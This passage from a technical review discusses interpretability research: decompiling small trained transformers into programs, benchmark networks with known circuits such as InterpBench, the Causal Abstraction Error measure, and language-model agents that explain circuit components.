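Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the method found a program for each of the eight. No network worked on the longer inputs for the other three tasks (binary addition, copying a list with repeats, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even), and the method failed on all three.

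The experiments also included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The network has to list the symbols that may come next. Decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 languages on which the network generalised, and for none of the other 3. In the other five of those 14, the network depended on layer normalisation in a way that no constant could reproduce. One of the five was the language of brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Success seems to depend on the particular network as well as the task.

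The program for depth four is a good example of what the method can find. It averages the tokens so far, which gives only proportions: a/n for opening brackets, b/n for closing ones and 1/n for the start marker. It allows another opening bracket when

a/n − b/n < 4 × 1/n

so the start marker turns proportions back into counts. The test strings were all correctly nested, however, and on those counting is enough. The match is therefore no evidence of how the network would treat a closing bracket that comes before its opening one, which is where many of the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained differed.

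Huang and colleagues take the overall pattern as support for the conjecture that networks generalise because they run short programs. The pattern is strong but has exceptions. For each of the eight tasks, the researchers trained ten more networks, varying only the random starting weights. On one task, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

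Huang and colleagues also checked whether the failures came only from erratic behaviour on long inputs. Six networks were almost perfect on the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. When they decompiled these networks on the training lengths alone, they obtained programs for three. For the other three, the match was still near zero after they put constants into the layer normalisation.

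### How far the program matches the inside

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" when its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. This tests outputs, so by itself it establishes only behavioural fit.

Requiring a 90% match is stricter than it sounds when outputs are long, because one wrong token makes the whole output count as a mismatch. For an output of 75 tokens, a 90% match requires agreement on about 99.86% of tokens if errors are independent. But a network that generalises is nearly always right, so any correct program would pass. For example, another program for copying a list counts the numbers written so far and looks up the next one by its position. This program is correct on every list, and the copying network is right on at least 99% of lists at every length tested, so the two would agree on at least 99% of lists.

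(The published figures for the extracted copying program don't quite fit together. It is right on 100% of lists, rounded to the nearest percent, but agrees with the network on only 94%. Two programs that are both right at least 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time, so the figures can't all come from the same inputs.)

The case for an internal match therefore has to come from the derivation. The exact translation provides one, but each later step can weaken it:

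| Step | What changes | What the step has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Trained constants replace the divisor | Outputs |
| Pruning | Trained constants replace signals | Outputs |
| Splitting MLPs | New MLPs replace the original | Outputs |
| Simple functions for MLPs | A fixed function and a fitted matrix replace the MLP | Outputs, after fitting the matrix to the MLP's own values |
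| Primitives for matrices | A matrix designed by hand replaces a learned one | Outputs |
| Retraining other matrices | New values replace the learned ones | Correct answers, and most of the match in outputs |

Pruning is the mildest of these changes because the remaining connections keep their original weights. But if two heads do the same job, pruning can remove one without changing the outputs, which would mislead a reader into thinking the network doesn't use it.

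Refitted MLPs are riskier. An MLP may compute something from two inputs jointly, while its replacement adds up separate functions of each. The replacement is still kept if the later layers give the same answers. Fitting a simple function to an MLP does compare internal values, since the fitted matrix minimises the squared distance to what the MLP produced. But there is no limit on the distance that remains, and whether the function is kept depends on the output match.

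The primitive matrices are scaled up by 10,000, which can turn a head that spread its attention over several tokens into one that picks a single token. The last step, training the matrices on the original task, is the most worrying because it rewards a program for being right rather than for resembling the network. Where the network is nearly always right, the output match barely distinguishes a program that resembles the network from one that is only right.

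These steps can also reduce the match in outputs. After the replacements, the match fell from 92% to 80% for one of two programs that find the majority in three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one of two programs that count from one number to another, leaving both below the threshold for faithfulness.

Even so, there is good reason to think these programs reflect the networks and not just the tasks. The first stage can only close gates and adjust constants, and a network has to reach 90%, or very close to it, at that stage. This requirement can exclude networks that perform well. The three networks that failed on their own training lengths solved their tasks almost perfectly at those lengths. For most of the six networks in that experiment, the method found short programs for the same task in other networks. If the method produced a correct program whenever one existed, it should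 have succeeded on those three networks.

The method can also find different programs in networks that behave alike. In one task, the network copies lists in which numbers may repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers may not. At one point in training, the program matched the current number and the previous number separately and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring numbers into a single label, and the program matched these labels. Both versions of the network copied more than 99% of the longest lists.

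So the outline of an extracted program (which heads matter and what they read) is probably well supported, but its exact functions and matrices are less so. An interchange intervention would test the final version directly. For the copying network, the base input could be 14, 23, 6, 9 and the source input 14, 6, 23, 9. The test would replace the first head's output at positions 3 and 4 in the base run with its output from the source run. Position 4 would then store 23 as its previous token, so after writing 14 and 23 the network should write 9 instead of 6. A network that copied by counting would still write 6. Huang and colleagues don't report a test like this, although their programs are unusually well suited to it because each variable is matched to a place in the network.

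### Messier and larger networks

Language models can now do some decompiling. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that plays the game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without training. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each received the weights and the game's rules, and each wrote a Python version of the network without running it. Both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

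That is again a match in outputs, but there is some internal evidence too. Both models identified two units that track the ball's direction and four that predict where it will land, which agrees with the design Astra gave when it wrote the network.

The network was also unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and its units worked like on/off switches. A network trained in the usual way for the same game has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

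The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled came from ordinary training, but they had at most four layers and each learned a single formal task. A language model would be much harder to decompile. For a task with 150 numbers, the matrix of scores between tokens has about 23,000 entries, which a person can read as a heatmap. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion. Layer normalisation is another problem. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models work without it with little loss of performance, but the program would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

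Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the model's training text is too varied. The model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is induction heads, which do in real language models what the copying program does here, but Huang and colleagues have not yet tried to decompile one.

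## Checking the tests on networks with known programs

When a program passes an interchange intervention on a language model, either the program is right or the test is too easy. We can't tell which, because nobody knows what program the model runs. A failure is just as ambiguous, since a correct program can fail if the experimenter looks for its variables in the wrong place.

Doctors judge a new blood test by trying it on people they already know to be ill or healthy. An experimenter can judge a test for machine-written programs in the same way, by building a network that runs a known program and checking that the test accepts that program and rejects others.

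### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to get such a network is to compile a RASP program with *Tracr*. Its main example is a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

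1. Draw a graph of which variables depend on which.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Turn each calculation at a single position into an MLP, and each calculation across positions into an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Place the parts in layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.
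6. Fill in the weight matrices.

Here an MLP computes `is_x`, and a head in the next layer averages it with even attention over the tokens so far. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 entries hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, so the alignment map comes with the network.

Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A method that only listed the components with nonzero weights would do very well on compiled networks but be useless on GPT-2.

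### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues therefore train ordinary-looking networks to follow the compiled programs. They start from interchange intervention training (IIT), which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced. IIT trains the network to pass the interchange test, which means giving the same answer as the program when the same swap is made in both.

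The original paper has an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0, from two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The map puts p in h₁ and q in h₂. Suppose only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source. Swapping in p from the source makes both values true, so the program returns "true". The network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and returns "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the IIA is 81.25%. One training update raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold to about 0.95, with small changes to the output weights. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the network's answers without swaps stay the same.

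IIT has a gap, because it only ever swaps states that the program accounts for. Suppose a program returns 3x + 2, and a network adds up three units to get its answer (the numbers are invented, but Gupta and colleagues use a similar case):

n₁ = 3x + 2, n₂ = x, n₃ = −x

If the map matches the program's result to n₁, every swap of n₁ succeeds because n₂ and n₃ cancel each other out. But swapping either n₂ or n₃ alone changes the answer, even though the program leaves both units out.

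Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the gap by swapping the left-out states too, and penalising the network if its answer moves away from the correct one:

loss = error on ordinary inputs + error after swaps of mapped states + w × error after swaps of left-out states

For the main models, Gupta and colleagues set w between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and trained until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data. When they set w to zero, which leaves plain IIT, some components outside the program had much larger effects than they should.

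InterpBench now has 86 of these networks. Of these, 85 implement short RASP programs for tasks such as counting or sorting, and one implements a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John. The networks' weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than compiled weights are.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the RASP networks to compare methods for finding which components matter. Edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate from the section on cost to connections between components, did poorly. A version that combines gradients from several points did about as well as ACDC, a slower method that intervenes on connections. This is a reason to be careful about screening candidate programs with a single gradient, although the study did not involve testing programs.

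### Explanations broken on purpose

InterpBench supplies right answers. To find out whether a test rejects wrong ones, someone also has to supply wrong explanations that look plausible. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, did this for ten systems, of which only one is a neural network:

| Detailed system | Accepted explanation | One way they broke it |
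|---|---|---|
| Gas particles | A gas law | Raised the density until the law fails |
| Individual predators and prey | Equations for the two populations | Made prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation | Set the rate of spreading to zero |
| Vibrations in a square lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Made heat spread ten times too fast |
| Magnetic spins on atoms | Ising model, a standard model of magnets | Doubled the coupling between spins |
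| Transformer compiled by Tracr | Program that ranks numbers | Reversed the ranks |
| Gene network from a fly embryo | One on/off rule between cells | Pointed the rule at the wrong cells |
| Wires of a circuit that adds | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | Used "or" where the circuit has "exclusive or" |
| Transistor voltages of a smaller adder | Logic gates | Made the same mistake |
| MOS 6502 processor | Its logic gates or instruction set | Fixed one bit of a register at 0 |

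They ran more than thirty measures on these pairs. Some compare only outputs. Others compare how outputs respond to changes in the input, or what information the internal states contain. The causal measures intervene inside the system. A good measure had to score at most 0.10 on a valid explanation and at least 0.15 on a broken one. The measures based on causal abstraction were best at telling valid explanations from broken ones, and they applied to more of the systems than most others. Several information measures gave high error scores even to valid explanations.

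### The Causal Abstraction Error

Their own measure is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE. One sample of it goes like this:

1. Choose some of the explanation's variables at random and set them to random values.
2. Use the alignment map backwards to find states of the detailed system that correspond to those values, and set them too.
3. In some samples, also overwrite the states that the explanation leaves out with noise.
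4. Run both, translate the system's result into the explanation's terms, and measure the distance between the two results.

The score is the average distance:

CAE = mean of D( E(Y | ν), τ(M(Y | μ)) )

Here E is the explanation, M is the detailed system, ν is the change to the explanation, μ is the matching change to the system, τ is the alignment map, Y is the set of variables compared, and D is the distance. A perfect explanation scores 0. A second version changes the system first and then translates that into a matching change to the explanation. Unlike both versions, IIA copies whatever value occurs on a source input and counts only whether the final answers agree.

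Méloux and colleagues then built six small cases in which a broken explanation is especially hard to catch:

| What the explanation gets wrong | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a resource that affects the prey population | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It leaves out a backup path to the answer | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It has the wrong intermediate value, and a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
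| It credits an intermediate value with an effect that it lacks | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It has the wrong rule for values that never occur | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It ignores an intermediate value that has an effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The case of the wrong intermediate value shows how much CAE depends on the map. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3, so both give 2x + 3. Copying m from a source with x = 6 gives 12 + 3 = 15 in the system and ⅔ × 18 + 3 = 15 in the explanation, so IIA detects no error. CAE sets m to the same value in both. If that value is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

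But the explanation would be correct if the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5. CAE catches an error here only because the map equates a 6 in the system with a 6 in the explanation. That is often reasonable for a physical system, but the states of a neural network have no units, so there is no fact about whether the network stores 2x or 3x until someone has fixed the map.

Two of the IIA results are also puzzling. In the last case, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. Copying m from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1 changes the system's answer from 5 to 8 but leaves the explanation's at 5, so IIA as usually defined should easily detect the difference. IIA also shouldn't detect the wrong rule for values that never occur, unless added noise produces those values, because it only copies values from real runs. These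 results probably reflect implementation details, and they are a weak reason to prefer CAE to IIA.

### Testing what the explanation leaves out

The backup path is the clearest argument for step 3. The explanation says that x determines m and m determines y. In the broken case, the system really computes

y = m or (a exclusive-or b)

where the explanation leaves out a and b. In ordinary runs a and b are equal, so the second part is always 0 and no test of m will expose it. Only changing a and b separately does. If m, a and b are random bits, the backup path changes the answer in a quarter of the samples, when m is 0 and a and b differ. Eleven such samples would reveal it with 95% probability.

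Méloux and colleagues conclude that causal measures are reliable only if they include step 3. Their reasoning is sound, but the evidence comes mainly from the two small cases at the top of the table. In most of the ten systems, the explanation leaves out no variables that the test could change, so CAE gives the same result with or without step 3. One appendix names the adding circuit and the gene network as the exceptions, but another lists the adding circuit as having no such variables.

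The adding circuit qualifies for that category in a way that could be abused. The explanation doesn't mention the wires between its gates, but the researchers declare them "internal", which exempts them from the test. This is harmless for a circuit whose design is public, but in a neural network someone could declare every inconvenient component internal.

The step can also make a correct explanation look worse. In the case with values that never occur, noise in the left-out variables sometimes pushed the system into unusual states, which raised the valid explanation's error. CAE therefore needed more samples than without the step. Ablation has the same problem with false information.

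The step needs adapting for a program that describes one attention head. Such a program leaves out the other heads without implying that they do nothing, so overwriting them with noise would prove little. The program does imply that some of the information in the head's input doesn't affect it. To test the previous-token program, an experimenter could replace the parts of the residual stream that encode word identity with values from another text, and check that the head still attends to the previous token.

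### Whether 30 interventions are enough

Méloux and colleagues report that CAE can stabilise with as few as 30 sampled interventions. In most of their systems, that number was enough for it to distinguish valid from broken explanations almost every time. The gas needed more interventions because its simulation is noisy. With noise added to the gene network, the version of CAE that starts from the explanation needed 25 to 30, while the version that starts from the system needed more.

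At each number of interventions, the experiment computed the score 100 times on the valid explanation and 100 times on the broken one, then used a statistical test to see whether the two groups of scores differed. Someone checking a program for a head has a harder task, because they have only one candidate and no valid version to compare it with.

The number also depends on how often the error shows. If a fraction p of interventions would reveal it, n interventions find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

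| Interventions that reveal the error | Chance of noticing it in 30 | Interventions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

Méloux and colleagues demonstrate this themselves with ranking programs they compiled for lists of 2 to 15 numbers. They tested an explanation that goes wrong only when the first number is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew with the length of the list, by about 2.5 per number by their calculation. A list of 15 would therefore need about 38, already more than 30. The transformer's depth and width made no difference, which is encouraging for testing large models, but only when errors are common.

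These calculations also assume that a correct explanation never disagrees with the system. Programs for attention heads are approximate, so a few disagreements are normal and the experimenter has to estimate how often they occur. That requires sample sizes in the hundreds, like the 385 pairs from the section on cost. Thirty interventions are a sensible first screen for a badly wrong program.

The published text gives CAE values only for the gas. At low density, both the ideal gas law and the more detailed van der Waals equation scored between 0.01 and 0.06, and above a density of 0.45 both had errors near 1. In between, the van der Waals equation stayed accurate up to higher densities than the ideal gas law, as physics predicts. So the score seems to measure how wrong an explanation is, at least for the gas. Small differences in score are less reliable. Méloux and colleagues describe the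 van der Waals equation as slightly better in most of the low-density conditions, but their table shows it scoring better in one of three, and each figure is based on ten samples.

### An agent on circuits with known roles

Networks with known programs can test a whole procedure as well as a single measure. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 InterpBench circuits to grade an agent that writes explanations. They left out the circuit for sentences about Mary and John because language models may have memorised it. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 components, each with a sentence describing its job and one of five labels:

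| Label | Job | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms one input at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more inputs | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes or no | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, and takes the components one at a time. It looks at the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the hypothesis survives. If not, it tries again, up to three hypotheses in all. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

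| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores look better than they are, because all the mappers, combiners and indicators are MLPs and all the aggregators and routers are attention heads. Labelling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of 163 right, or 64%, without looking at any network. Qwen scores three percentage points higher than this, and the best model scores fifteen points higher.

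### Where the agent goes wrong

Khan and colleagues find that failures arise more often in validation than in the first hypothesis. One of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations on a sample of 17 components. The three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2, and Qwen averaged 1.41. The plans for testing those hypotheses scored lower: 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. GPT-5.4 then lost much of its advantage because almost half of its code failed, often through ordinary programming mistakes.

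This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite like for like, because a hypothesis could get full marks for following from the observations and still be false. The sample is also small, and the two raters agreed much less about the plans than about the final descriptions. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may also make fewer coding mistakes.

When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage and kept the first hypothesis, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 point with Qwen. Validation therefore helps if the model can carry it out, but most of the score comes from the first hypothesis.

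A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, suggests why. Across 31 circuits, Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network for only 15 of them. For four circuits, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description therefore shows only behavioural fit, even when an interpretability agent writes it.

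### What a correct label shows about a program

A correct label is more specific to the component, but it still gives little information about a program. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, the head's true label is "aggregator", and HyVE with Claude described the head as computing the running fraction. It also described the head as attending mainly to the x's, but the head attends evenly to every token so far.

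Written as programs, the two versions differ widely. At the end of "x a c x", the true head gives each token a weight of 1/4, so averaging `is_x` gives 1/2. A program that attended only to the x's would give each of them a weight of 1/2, and the average would be 1, whatever the text. The IoU between the two rows of weights is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. So a correct label can come with a program that fits poorly and gives the wrong answer.

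The agent's own experiment could not have revealed the mistake. It replaced the head's output with its average and checked that the network's answer got worse in proportion to the fraction of x's, but both versions predict that the head matters. Comparing the attention on x's with the attention on other tokens would have shown which version was right.

### How far the results carry over

All these networks are small. The InterpBench circuits that Khan and colleagues use have about two components on average and ten at most, and each network does one task. The transformer in Méloux and colleagues' main benchmark ranks three numbers.

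Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. The ranking of the describing models on small networks was a poor guide to their ranking on this real one. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the known circuits, got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components is a small sample, and the reference answers come from the researchers' own interventions.

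The real model also contained a backup head, which SIIT would have trained out. Claude first proposed that this head carries the third number to the end of the sum. Ablating the head had no effect, so Claude rejected that idea and proposed that the head is a backup. With two stronger heads already ablated, ablating it cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. SIIT penalises any component outside the program that affects the answer, so a test can do well on InterpBench networks without having to handle an undocumented backup.

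A further problem is that Gupta and colleagues train their networks until interchange interventions succeed every time. An interchange test with the intended map will therefore accept the intended program, but this isn't evidence that it would accept the right program in a normally trained network. The training may also favour other methods that swap states over methods that don't.

If the swaps can't distinguish between two variables, the answer key may list the wrong one. For example, the key lists one MLP as detecting x's, but the MLP could instead encode which token it sees and leave the next head to pick out the x's. Every swap would give the same result, and the label "indicator" would be wrong. That seems not to have happened in this network, because HyVE found that the MLP's output differs greatly between x and other tokens (a distance of about 2.65) and hardly at all among the others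 (0.04 to 0.07). Finding this out required looking at the activations. Compiled networks don't have this problem, since their weights were written to compute each variable, so it makes sense to test a method on them as well as on networks like this one.

These benchmarks differ most from a real search in how they get the alignment map. Méloux and colleagues built theirs by hand, and InterpBench fixes in advance which component does what, but a search on a language model has to find the map. CAE scores whatever combination of network, program and map it is given, so, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, it does not guard against a map that is too flexible. A harder benchmark would hide the map, give the search one correct program and several wrong ones for the same task, and count how often the search finds a map that makes a wrong program pass.
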